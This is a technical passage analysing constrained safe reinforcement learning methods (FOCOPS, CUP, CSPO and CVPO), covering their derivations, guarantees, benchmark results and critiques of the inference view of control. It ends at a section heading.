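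Multiplying both sides of this equation by −η shows that minimising the divergence from the target is the same as maximising the combined advantage minus η times the divergence from the current policy. With fixed multipliers, the two stages of FOCOPS therefore reduce to gradient ascent on the Lagrangian of the trust region problem.

Each iteration has four steps:

- The agent collects a batch of data with the current policy, and critics estimate the advantages.
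- The algorithm raises ν if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.
- The network takes gradient steps on small random parts of the batch, leaving out any state where its divergence from the old policy exceeds δ.
- Training on the batch stops early if the average divergence exceeds δ.

An average KL limit lets a policy change sharply in a rare state. Excluding individual states from the update only partly addresses this weakness. It applies only to states in the batch, and the policy can still change in an excluded state because updates from other states change the shared parameters.

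A more serious problem arises when the network cannot represent the target. Suppose the network in the three-action example has to give the first two actions the same probability. The target would lower the cost from 0.400 to 0.313, but the closest policy the network can represent is (0.392, 0.392, 0.215), which raises the cost to 0.471. With a cost limit of 0.400, CPO would not make this change, because it applies the limit to policies that the network can represent.

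The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had a similar restriction. They sampled actions from a normal distribution with the same spread in every state, so they could not act more cautiously near a hazard by narrowing the spread only there.

### What the FOCOPS guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues apply CPO's worst-case bound to the target policy. Under this bound, the policy's cost can exceed the limit by up to 1,980 ε_C in their speed-limit tasks (δ = 0.02, γ = 0.99) and by up to about 11,257 ε_C in their circle tasks (δ = 0.04, γ = 0.995). The figure for the circle tasks is twice the one for CPO's original settings.

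Even this loose bound applies only to the ideal target, which the practical algorithm does not compute. The bound requires exact multipliers, but FOCOPS fixes η at a value found by trial and error and adjusts ν gradually. With η fixed, the target's divergence may be larger or smaller than δ. The agent then acts with the fitted network, whose cost may differ from the target's.

The rule for ν comes from the derivative of the function that the multipliers minimise:

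(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)) − E[A_C(s, a)], with s ~ ρ_π and a ~ π*

In the paper's main text, the last term contains the reward advantage, but the derivation in the appendix shows that it should be the cost advantage. The misprint doesn't affect the algorithm, which sets this term to zero. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the target is close to the current policy, whose average advantage is zero. This leaves the usual primal-dual update, with an upper limit ν_max on the multiplier.

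The missing term can matter even when the policies are close. In the three-action example, where a run is one step and the factor 1 − γ drops out, suppose the cost limit is 0.35. At η = 0.5 and ν = 1, the target policy's cost is 0.313, so ν is higher than necessary. Lowering ν to about 0.85 would bring the cost to 0.35 and raise the reward from 0.687 to 0.710. The full derivative would therefore lower ν, but the practical rule raises it because it uses only the current policy's cost of 0.40, which is over the limit.

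FOCOPS can therefore suffer from the lag that makes primal-dual methods oscillate. It also has no equivalent of CPO's line search. Early stopping keeps the network close to the old policy, so the surrogate should remain fairly accurate, but no step requires the surrogate cost to be within the limit.

### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit, and repeated the Circle task with the ant and the humanoid. In the speed tasks, the cost at each step was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the cost of an agent trained without a constraint. They ran each method with 10 random seeds. The table shows average results after training.

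| Task | Cost limit | CPO reward | CPO cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 | 100.3 | 1,830 | 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 | 150.1 | 1,612 | 152.4 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,167 | 80.4 | 1,953 | 81.8 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 3,953 | 15.8 | 4,530 | 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 1,040 | 78.1 | 2,486 | 81.3 |
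| Ant-Circle | 50.0 | 391 | 50.0 | 966 | 49.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50.0 | 671 | 47.9 | 1,106 | 49.9 |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO in every task. Its average cost slightly exceeded the limit in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, while CPO's average cost was never above the limit. In Swimmer and Ant-Circle, the initial policy's cost was over the limit, which breaks the assumption behind the formula for the target. In both tasks, ν rose until the cost fell to about the limit.

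The comparison with CPO does not show that solving for action probabilities caused the improvement. In the speed tasks, FOCOPS could take up to 320 gradient steps on each batch, while CPO took one. FOCOPS also had a larger trust region, with δ at 0.02 or 0.04, compared with 0.01 for CPO.

PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable ν, is a closer comparison. It used the same batch size, number of passes through the data and learning rates as FOCOPS, but with clipping instead of the KL penalty. FOCOPS earned more reward in all eight tasks, and the gap was especially large for Humanoid, at 4,530 against 471. This is better evidence that the form of the FOCOPS update helps.

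For each method and speed task, Zhang and colleagues also selected the training run with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit at the end, and tested its policy with 10 new random seeds. FOCOPS again had the highest reward in five of the six tasks, but its average cost exceeded the limit in three. In Humanoid, for example, the cost was 21.6 against a limit of 20.1. A policy that met the limit at the end of training therefore did not always meet it in later runs.

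The sensitivity tests covered values of the temperature η from 0.1 to 5 and measured each reward as a share of what an unconstrained agent earned. This share averaged between 0.70 and 0.73 across the six speed tasks for η from 1 to 3, but fell to 0.53 at 0.1 and 0.63 at 5. Average cost hardly changed, which suggests that the adjustable ν compensated for a poor choice of η.

Raising the cap ν_max from 2 to infinity also made little difference. A cap of 1 was too low for some tasks, raising cost by 30 per cent in HalfCheetah and 22 per cent in Swimmer compared with a cap of 2. Zhang and colleagues call the method largely insensitive to these settings, which is fair for the middle of each range.

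### CUP: reward first, then cost

Gradient-only training also works with PCPO's order of steps, in which the reward step comes first and a correction for cost follows. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, a different team from PCPO's, developed this combination as CUP. CUP does not solve for action probabilities. It improves the network in two stages:

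maximise L_R(π′) − B_R √KL

then find the closest policy with L_C(π′) + B_C √KL ≤ d

The square-root terms have the same form as the penalties in the worst-case bounds, but the designer chooses the coefficients B_R and B_C. In the second stage, CUP alternates between gradient steps on the network and updates of a stored multiplier ν. This avoids Taylor expansions and the matrix H, but ν can lag, as it does in FOCOPS.

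CUP's theory concerns generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to estimate advantages from runs. After each action, the critic's prediction error is the immediate reward, plus γ times the predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current one. GAE sums this error and later ones, weighting the error l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. The estimate relies mostly on the critic when λ is near 0 and mostly on the recorded rewards, which are noisier, when λ is near 1. FOCOPS and other methods used GAE in practice, but their bounds assumed exact advantages.

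Yang and colleagues derived bounds for surrogates that contain GAE. These reduce to CPO's bounds when λ = 0, but for larger λ they contain a factor that grows with the number of states. At the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the divergence coefficient is larger than CPO's once a problem has more than about 21 states. A robot's state is continuous, so this version of the bound gives no finite limit on the robot's cost.

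Earlier that year, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) had claimed tighter bounds than those of CPO and FOCOPS. The error term in that version had the number of states in its denominator, so it shrank as the number of states grew. The later version moved the number of states to the numerator and claims only to unify the bounds with CPO's.

A further problem is that the safety theorem for CUP can't hold as printed. The amount by which it allows cost to exceed the limit is proportional to B_C, the weight of the safety margin in the second stage, so cost could not exceed the limit when B_C is zero. But without that margin, CUP would only require the surrogate cost to be within the limit, and the true cost can be higher than the surrogate.

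CUP's experimental results were stronger than its theoretical results. Yang and colleagues tested CUP on five tasks with 10 seeds each and found that it met the cost limit and achieved higher reward than FOCOPS on all five. In Hopper, where the limit was 83, CUP's reward was 2,026 at a cost of 80, while FOCOPS's was 1,688 at a cost of 102.

The baselines in that comparison performed far worse than in the FOCOPS paper. On Humanoid, with nearly the same limit, FOCOPS earned a reward of 543 instead of 4,530, and CPO earned 327 instead of 3,953. These large gaps suggest differences in implementation or length of training, so CUP's Humanoid reward of 1,067 does not show that CUP outperforms a well-trained FOCOPS agent.

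### Whether the penalties shift the solution

Belouadah and colleagues, who proposed CSPO, object that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP do not preserve the solution of the original constrained problem. This objection looks mistaken for FOCOPS. The KL penalty is measured from the current policy, where its gradient is zero. If training converges with ν below its cap, the reward gradient g must therefore equal νb, where b is the cost gradient. The rule for ν also requires the cost to be either at the limit, or below it with ν at zero. These are the conditions for a local solution of the original problem.

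The objection applies more strongly to CUP. Near the current policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so its square root grows in proportion to the length. If B_R is large enough, the penalty therefore outweighs the gain from any small step. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, where g = (3, 4) and H is the identity matrix, the reward stage would leave the policy unchanged if B_R were above about 7.1. CUP can avoid stopping too early if B_R shrinks towards zero during training.

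### CSPO: a correction that depends on steepness

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) also uses only gradients, but it works directly on the network's parameters. It keeps the ordinary primal-dual update and corrects for violations by an amount that depends on how steeply cost changes with the parameters.

If the current cost exceeds the limit by c, the shortest change in the parameters that removes the excess, according to the linear approximation, is

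x = −c b/‖b‖²

Here ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient, which measures the steepness, so a shorter step is enough where the slope is steeper. PCPO makes the same correction with its L² projection when a policy is above the limit. Because sampled gradients are noisy, Belouadah and colleagues aim to remove only a fraction κ (kappa) of the excess, which they write as α.

CSPO does not take this step directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to κ/2 times the squared excess divided by ‖b‖². The gradient of the penalty has the same effect as raising the cost multiplier from ν to

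ν + κ max(0, L_C(π′) − d)/‖b‖²

The extra term depends on the current violation, so it acts before the stored ν has grown, and it disappears once the surrogate cost is back within the limit. The penalty and its slope are zero for every feasible policy, so the conditions for a solution stay the same.

For example, if a policy is 0.3 over the limit and κ = 0.85, the correction adds 0.255 to the multiplier when b = (0, 1). If cost is twice as steep, with b = (0, 2), it adds only 0.064. A small gradient step of a given size lowers the predicted cost by the same amount in both cases. An unscaled penalty would lower it four times as fast on the steeper slope, which makes overshooting more likely.

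The fraction κ is exact only for a single gradient step of size 1 in the linear approximation. In practice, CSPO takes many smaller steps with PPO's clipping, and it limits and smooths the steepness estimate to reduce noise, so κ is better understood as the strength of the correction.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the violation when it exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/κ. Below that threshold, the update towards higher reward can outweigh the correction, so the policy may stay slightly over the limit until ν rises.

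The steepness ‖b‖ measures distance between parameters rather than between policies, so two networks that behave identically can receive different corrections if their parameters have different scales. Belouadah and colleagues suggest using the Fisher matrix in future work. This would reduce the problem but bring back second-order information.

### How quickly CSPO recovers

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on five running or swimming tasks with a speed limit and four navigation tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They set κ to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

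CSPO stayed within the cost limit in all nine tasks. In the four navigation tasks, it achieved the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. On PointGoal, where a simple robot moves between goals while avoiding hazards, CSPO had a reward of 23.8 and a cost of 23.7, while FOCOPS had a reward of 15.6 and a cost of 30.8. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS achieved a higher reward than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), with both under the limit.

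The table gives the average recovery time, in epochs of 20,000 steps, for CSPO, FOCOPS and two other methods. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to a primal-dual method but does not scale the penalty by steepness.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 39.5 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
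| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 35.7 |

CSPO recovered fastest in six of the nine tasks, and APPO in Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the exceptions to CSPO's deliberate caution where the cost function is steep. In HalfCheetah, CSPO took 7.5 epochs to recover from violations in the steepest regions and 4.2 in the flattest. They argue that this caution preserves reward, but in the three tasks where APPO was faster, the share of reward that CSPO kept during recovery was less than one percentage point higher than APPO's.

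Faster recovery did not always mean less time over the limit. On Ant, CSPO's violations were much shorter on average than PPO-Lagrangian's, but each method spent about 122 epochs over the limit, so CSPO must have crossed it more often. On Humanoid, CSPO spent 101 epochs over the limit, compared with 79 for FOCOPS and 36 for CUP.

The evidence for the steepness scaling itself is indirect. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's advantage over APPO and PPO-Lagrangian to the scaling, but PPO-Lagrangian has no quadratic penalty, and APPO's penalty can begin before the policy reaches the limit. The scaling also depends on an accurate cost gradient, and they acknowledge that the gradient may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly.

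On PointGoal, larger values of κ reduced cost faster but temporarily lowered reward. Setting κ automatically from the size of the violation controlled cost about as well as a well-chosen fixed value, but did not consistently yield higher reward.

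## Safe control as variational inference

Statistical inference works backward from an observed outcome to its probable causes. Liu and colleagues' Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) treats safe control as such a problem. It assumes that the agent has succeeded and infers which actions probably led to the success, considering only action distributions whose expected cost is within the limit. The resulting distribution has the same exponential form as the FOCOPS target, but CVPO calculates both multipliers from scratch at every update and can learn from stored data.

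### Reasoning backwards from success

Suppose that each run τ (tau) either succeeds or fails, and that the probability of success grows exponentially with the run's return R(τ):

p(success | τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/η)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the temperature η sets how strongly success depends on the return. Success is a device for turning rewards into probabilities, and the agent never observes it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that a probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards that are never positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this requirement without changing the problem.

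In the three-action example used for FOCOPS, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the current policy picks each action equally often. With η = 0.5, the probabilities of success are 1, 0.67 and 0.14 after the subtraction. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the actions given success are 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075. These match the FOCOPS target for ν = 0 and η = 0.5, so conditioning on success reweights the current policy exponentially.

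### Success through luck

Exact conditioning is dangerous when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a safe action always returns 2, while a gamble returns 6 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9, an average of −8.4. If the agent initially picks each action equally often and η = 1, the probability that it gambled, given that it succeeded, is 85 per cent. The rare win has such a high return that it accounts for most successes.

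Levine explains that conditioning on success changes the probabilities of events in the environment as well as those of actions. The resulting policy behaves as if the agent could partly control chance events. To prevent this, he lets the action probabilities change but holds the environment's transition probabilities at their true values. The gamble's weight then depends on its average return, and the probability of choosing it falls to about 0.003 per cent. CVPO uses the same restriction, so it does not seek risk in this way.

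### The evidence lower bound

With the environment held fixed, the exact posterior may not be available, so variational inference searches for the best distribution among those allowed. Let q(a|s) be the variational distribution, an auxiliary set of action probabilities. Let q(τ) be the probability of a run when the agent acts according to q, and p_π(τ) the probability of the same run under the policy π. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) gives

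ln p(success) = ln E[p(success | τ) p_π(τ)/q(τ)], with τ ~ q

The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

ln p(success) ≥ E[ln p(success | τ)] − E[ln(q(τ)/p_π(τ))], with τ ~ q

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where the evidence is the supposed success. Its first term is the expected return divided by η, plus a constant. The second is the KL divergence between the two distributions of runs. The environment's probabilities are the same in q(τ) and p_π(τ), so they cancel and leave only the action probabilities. Multiplying by η and dropping the constant gives

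expected return of q − η × (total KL divergence of q from π along the run)

Maximising the ELBO therefore means maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. In the three-action example, the log-probability of success is −0.51. The bound is −0.80 when q equals the current policy and −0.51 when q equals the posterior. In general, the gap between the log-probability and the bound is the KL divergence of q from the posterior.

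Levine treats discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step, which discounts the KL terms along with the rewards. Liu and colleagues discount only the rewards, so in an endless run the total KL penalty would be infinite for any q that kept differing from π by a fixed amount. Their algorithm avoids this by limiting the average divergence per state.

The ELBO depends on both q and the policy network, and the method improves it in two alternating stages. The E-step chooses q with the network fixed, and the M-step fits the network to q. These names come from expectation maximisation, a standard technique in statistics.

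### Earlier methods without a cost limit

Before the exponential formula was used in deep reinforcement learning, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) derived it in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* from an optimisation problem with no success event. They were concerned that a policy that only copies the best observed actions discards much of the information in the data and settles too early on a poor solution. Their method, REPS, maximises return while limiting the KL divergence between the new and observed state-action distributions. It finds the temperature by minimising a convex dual function.

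REPS did not entirely prevent early convergence. In a simulation of robot table tennis, where it learned to choose among prepared strokes, it could stall at a success rate of about 39 per cent after starting from about 24 per cent. Better starting policies led to rates of up to 59 per cent.

In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues combined neural networks with the inference view, which they trace back at least to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997. Their method, MPO, chooses only the action probabilities and takes the states from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A critic can then score many candidate actions in each stored state without new interaction with the environment.

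MPO also replaces the KL penalty with a KL limit. A suitable penalty coefficient is hard to choose in advance because rewards can be on any scale, whereas a limit on divergence has the same meaning in every task. The algorithm then solves for η instead of fixing it. On an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 runs to do at least as well as PPO did after about a million.

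### Restricting the answer to safe distributions

CVPO adds a cost limit d to this scheme. The success event still depends only on reward, but q must be one of the distributions whose expected discounted cost is at most d.

Variational inference can impose this limit because it searches over distributions, each of which has an expected cost. Bayes' rule cannot do so directly, because it conditions on events within a run, such as a collision, while the limit in a CMDP applies to an average over runs. Variational inference returns the allowed distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence. If the posterior exceeds the limit, a gap remains in the bound. In the three-action example, the posterior's expected cost is 0.628, so a limit of 0.35 rules it out.

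The E-step of CVPO solves the problem

maximise E[Q_R(s, a)], with s ~ ρ and a ~ q

subject to three conditions:

- The expected cost value, E[Q_C(s, a)], is at most d.
- The average KL divergence of q from the current policy is at most δ.
- The probabilities q(a|s) add up to 1 in every state.

Here ρ is a distribution over states, and Q_R and Q_C are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost under the current policy. As in FOCOPS, the problem is convex because q is non-parametric.

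Benchmarks usually set the limit as an undiscounted total cost per run. Liu and colleagues convert it to a discounted limit by assuming that cost is equally likely at every step. For example, with γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000 becomes 2.5.

### Solving for the two multipliers

The Lagrangian has the same structure as in FOCOPS, so its maximum has the same form:

q(a|s) = π(a|s) exp((Q_R(s, a) − νQ_C(s, a))/η) / Z(s)

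Substituting this formula into the Lagrangian leaves a function of two variables, which CVPO minimises over nonnegative values:

g(η, ν) = νd + ηδ + η E[ln Z(s)], with s ~ ρ

The slope of g in ν is d minus the expected cost of q, and its slope in η is δ minus the divergence of q from the current policy. Raising ν therefore lowers g when the expected cost exceeds d, and raising η lowers g when the divergence exceeds δ. At a minimum where both multipliers are positive, both slopes are zero, so q meets both limits exactly.

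In the three-action example, let the cost limit be 0.35 and the KL limit 0.1. The dual has its minimum at η = 0.64 and ν = 0.91, which gives

q = (0.240, 0.550, 0.210)

The expected cost is 0.350, the divergence is 0.100 and the expected reward rises from 0.600 to 0.680. The minimum of g is also 0.680, so no allowed distribution has a higher expected reward.

### When the solution is unique, and when none exists

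Liu and colleagues assume that at least one distribution meets the cost limit and lies strictly inside the trust region. If its cost is also strictly below the limit, this is Slater's condition, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist and also justified CPO's dual.

They also prove that the multipliers are unique under three further conditions: Q_R and Q_C must each vary across actions, Q_R must not be proportional to Q_C, and ν must be finite. If Q_R did not vary, there would be nothing to improve, and if Q_C did not vary, the choice of action could not affect whether the policy met the limit.

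The condition on proportionality is slightly too weak as stated, because the proof also has to exclude cases where Q_R equals a multiple of Q_C plus a constant. If Q_R = 2Q_C + 1, for example, q depends only on the ratio (2 − ν)/η, so the multipliers ν = 1 and η = 0.5 give the same q as ν = 0 and η = 1. The dual is linear along the line through such pairs, so it is not strictly convex.

This gap matters little in practice, because when the dual averages over a batch of states, a single state without such a link makes it strictly convex. Tasks with a speed limit come closest to having this problem, since the same movement produces both reward and cost.

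A more serious failure occurs when no distribution in the trust region meets the cost limit. In the three-action example, the lowest expected cost within a KL limit of 0.1 is about 0.219. If the cost limit is 0.2, the dual has no minimum and keeps falling as ν and η grow together. ν cannot grow without bound on its own because, with η fixed, a large enough ν would move q onto the lowest-cost action, which meets the cost limit but exceeds the KL limit.

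As both multipliers grow, the weight on reward, 1/η, shrinks to zero, and q approaches the lowest-cost distribution in the trust region, (0.143, 0.377, 0.480). In theory, CVPO then resembles CPO's recovery step, but a numerical solver must stop at finite multipliers, and the result depends on where it stops. Liu and colleagues expect this case to be rare because the E-step can use a much larger trust region than the M-step.

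### The same formula as FOCOPS

FOCOPS uses advantages where CVPO uses action values, but the difference between them, V(s), cancels. The two methods therefore give identical action probabilities for the same policy, critics and multipliers.

CVPO's main advances over FOCOPS are the conditions for uniqueness and a practical way of finding the multipliers. FOCOPS also starts from a non-parametric policy and has a dual with two variables, which Zhang and colleagues considered impractical to solve because of Z(s). Liu and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their result from FOCOPS partly because FOCOPS optimises a parametric policy and they provide the dual in analytical form.

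| | FOCOPS | CVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature η | Fixed after trial and error | Solved for at each update |
| Cost multiplier ν | Stored and adjusted gradually | Solved for at each update |
| Data | Runs of the current policy | Runs of current and earlier policies |
| Actions scored in each state | The action the agent took | 32 actions sampled from the current policy |

CVPO can do this because its critics can score actions that the agent never took, so an average over 32 samples can replace the sum in Z(s). FOCOPS instead estimates advantages from recorded runs, which contain one action per visited state. In CVPO, a standard optimisation routine then finds η and ν for a batch of 300 stored states. Solving for ν at each update removes the lag of a stored multiplier, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more computation.

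### What "optimal" means for q

Liu and colleagues call q optimal and feasible. It exactly solves the convex problem in the E-step, but that problem uses several substitutes for the quantities that determine real reward and cost.

The method uses learned critics in place of the true values, and the exponential formula can amplify their errors. If a critic underestimates an action's cost, that action receives too much weight. With the multipliers from the example, η = 0.64 and ν = 0.91, underestimating the cost by 0.5 doubles the weight. Gao and colleagues found that cost critics in other methods underestimated cost during training, and Liu and colleagues list better cost estimates as future work.

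The sampled actions also limit q, because it can give weight only to them. If the current policy chooses a safe manoeuvre only 1 per cent of the time, 32 samples will miss it with a probability of about 72 per cent. If they miss it, q gives the manoeuvre no weight in that state, however good the critics are.

In the original problem, ρ depends on q, so the expected reward is not linear in the action probabilities. REPS handles this by choosing the frequencies of states and actions together. MPO and CVPO instead treat ρ as fixed and use states from the replay buffer in place of those q would visit. CPO also holds the states fixed but draws them from the current policy, whereas a replay buffer may contain many states that the agent no longer visits. As a result, q can be too cautious if old, dangerous states dominate the batch, or take too much risk if the batch has few examples of a new danger.

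The least visible substitution is in the values. Q_C is the expected cost of taking one action and then following the old policy, so the E-step counts the effect of choosing a different action only once, although an agent that followed q would choose differently at every step. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call their E-step a partial maximisation for this reason, and Liu and colleagues also call theirs partial.

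The difference can be large in the two-state version of the circle task, where the agent drifts out of the strip with probability 0.05 and has an expected cost of 9.48, just under the limit of 10. If drifting out earns more reward, the critics are exact and the states come from the current policy, an E-step with a KL limit of 0.1 can raise the probability of drifting out to about 0.18. The E-step calculates an average cost value of 9.6, within the limit, but an agent that followed q throughout would have a cost of about 30.

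CPO would have rejected the change, because its surrogate would have predicted a cost of about 32. The surrogate multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 in this example, to account for a change that applies at every step. FOCOPS has the same factor in its cost constraint but CVPO does not, so their multipliers can differ even though they use the same formula for the probabilities.

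The substitution can also make the E-step too strict. If the probability of drifting out is 0.06, the expected cost is 11.27. Reducing that probability to 0.05 would bring the true cost back under the limit. But the E-step uses cost values computed as if the agent returned to the old policy after one step, so their average would be 11.27 even if q never drifted out. No distribution satisfies the E-step's cost limit, so ν grows without bound.

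CVPO reduces the harm in two ways. The agent acts with the policy network, not with q, and the M-step lets the network move only part of the way towards q. The critics then evaluate the new policy before later updates. If training converges with q equal to the policy, the mismatch between their values disappears. During training, however, a q that is feasible in the E-step may still be unsafe for the agent to follow. Liu and colleagues' proof that the ELBO never falls does not cover this mismatch, because it uses q's own values where the algorithm uses the old policy's.

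### The objection about uncertainty

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects to the inference view itself. An agent that is still learning is uncertain how its environment works, and it should consider that some actions would teach it more than others. Treating expected rewards as log-probabilities ignores this uncertainty.

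They illustrate the problem with a choice among N actions. The first has a known reward of 1. The second has a fixed but unknown reward, equally likely to be +2 or −2, so one trial reveals it. Every other action has a reward slightly below 1. If the agent will make many choices, it should try the second action immediately, then keep choosing it if the reward is +2 and switch to the first action otherwise.

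The inference method uses only the second action's average reward, which is 0. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, it chooses that action about 4 per cent of the time, although the action has a 50 per cent chance of being the best. At a temperature of 0.1, the method chooses it about once in 200,000 times. The "posterior" over actions therefore differs from the probability that each action is optimal, given what the agent knows.

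O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, which is the total reward lost compared with an agent that knows the environment. The best possible strategy had an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, had a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard method based on the inference view, grew with the number of actions.

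Their proposed fix, K-learning, averages the exponential of the reward over the agent's beliefs instead of taking the exponential of the average. In the example with ten actions, this raises the probability of trying the second action from 4 to 13 per cent at a temperature of 1, and to more than 99 per cent at 0.1. The same kind of averaging made the gamble attractive in Levine's account of random environments, where it was harmful because the odds were the same every time. It is useful in this example because a single trial resolves the agent's uncertainty, provided that a bad result is tolerable.

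*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends the objection to longer tasks. In its example, an agent must move right through a chain of L states to discover whether the last one has a reward of +1 or −1. Each move has a small cost, and the agent can leave at any state. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability 0.5 at each state, so the number of runs it needs to reach the end grows like 2^L.

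They instead define success as the event that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. Under this definition, an agent that has moved right once should continue to the end, because only a reward of +1 could have justified the first move. An agent that acts on the posterior for this event reaches the end in two runs on average. That posterior is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it with a variational method, VAPOR. The flaw in the usual approach is therefore its definition of success, and inference with a better definition can explore efficiently.

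*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) defends the inference view differently, by redefining optimal behaviour as the whole posterior distribution over behaviours rather than the most probable one. This makes the view internally consistent, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to find a hidden reward quickly.

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that popular methods based on the inference view, such as MPO, can work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. They also accept using the probabilities as dummy variables in an optimisation method, as long as nobody mistakes them for real beliefs about which action is best.

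Given this second concession, the objection leaves most of CVPO intact. FOCOPS derives the same formula by constrained optimisation, without any success event, so the E-step's mathematics does not depend on interpreting the problem as inference. The objection does undermine the interpretation of q as what the agent should believe about the best safe actions. It also applies to how CVPO explores, because CVPO's critics give a single estimate for each action, with no measure of its uncertainty.

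CVPO also ignores uncertainty about cost. It gives the same weight to an action with a well-established cost of 0.2 and to a barely tested one whose estimated cost is also 0.2. K-learning's optimism about uncertain rewards can help an agent learn, but it cannot simply be copied to the cost critic, because underestimating a danger can cause harm. A cautious agent would instead count an uncertain cost as higher than its average.

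## Fitting the policy to the safe distribution

The E-step of CVPO produces q only for a batch of stored states. The agent will encounter states outside that batch, so the M-step trains the policy network to imitate q. The M-step has no cost limit of its own, so the new policy's safety depends on how closely the network can match q and how far it moves from the old policy.

### Weighted maximum likelihood

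The M-step solves

maximise E[ln π_θ(a|s)], with s ~ ρ and a ~ q, subject to KL(π‖π_θ) ≤ δ_M

Here π is the old policy, and δ_M limits the divergence averaged over states. Weighted maximum likelihood trains the network on the sampled actions, weighting each by its probability under q. Without the KL limit, the solution would be the network that minimizes KL(q‖π_θ).

For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the solution is a mixture of the old policy and q. In the three-action example, the old policy picks each action equally often and has a cost of 0.400, while q = (0.240, 0.550, 0.210) exactly meets the limit of 0.350. If δ_M is 0.001, the policy moves only about a tenth of the way to q, to (0.324, 0.355, 0.321), and its cost of 0.395 is still over the limit.

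### A prior that becomes a trust region

The full ELBO also contains ln p(θ), where p(θ) is a prior probability for the network's parameters. The M-step then maximises

η E[ln π_θ(a|s)] + ln p(θ)

This is maximum a posteriori estimation, which gave MPO its name. Liu and colleagues use a normal prior centred on the current parameters. If its covariance is Σ and the parameters change by x, ln p(θ) is a constant minus ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

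Near the current policy, the KL divergence is about ½ xᵀHx, where H is the Fisher matrix. The prior therefore turns into a KL penalty if Σ⁻¹ is proportional to H. With Σ = H⁻¹/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the prior, dividing the objective by η gives

E[ln π_θ(a|s)] − β KL(π‖π_θ)

Liu and colleagues then replace this penalty with the limit δ_M, as in the E-step.

However, their main text gives the covariance as H/(ηβ), without the inverse. The appendix repeats this and incorrectly describes xᵀH⁻¹x as the second-order expansion of the KL divergence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues made the same slip in the MPO paper four years earlier.

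Using the printed prior would make a large difference. Suppose H has diagonal entries 100 and 0.01, so the first parameter affects behaviour far more than the second. With ηβ = 1, the correct prior has standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. The printed one has 10 and 0.1, so the parameter that affects behaviour most would also vary most. The algorithm is unaffected because it limits the KL divergence itself.

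### One training epoch

With the settings from the 2022 experiments, one epoch of CVPO works as follows:

- The current policy runs for 20 episodes, and the algorithm adds the data to the replay buffer.
- The algorithm draws 300 transitions from the buffer. It trains each critic to predict the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted value of the next state, which a slowly changing copy of the critic supplies.
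- The E-step scores 32 sampled actions in each of these states, 9,600 in all, and computes q.
- The policy network takes six gradient steps towards q.
- The slow copies of the networks move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current ones.

The policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, and the M-step limits changes in its mean and covariance separately. Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced this split so that the policy could move quickly towards better actions without losing the random variation it needs for exploration. CVPO's limits are 0.001 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance. For a single action variable, the mean can therefore move by up to about 4.5 per cent of a standard deviation per update, and the standard deviation can change by up to about 1 per cent. MPO used a limit of 0.1 for the mean, allowing a shift ten times as large.

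CVPO enforces these two limits less strictly than those in the E-step, using a stored multiplier for each, as in a primal-dual method. It thus removes the lagging multiplier for cost but introduces two for the size of the policy change. The published algorithm has no line search or early stopping to catch an update that changes the policy too much.

### When fitting undoes safety

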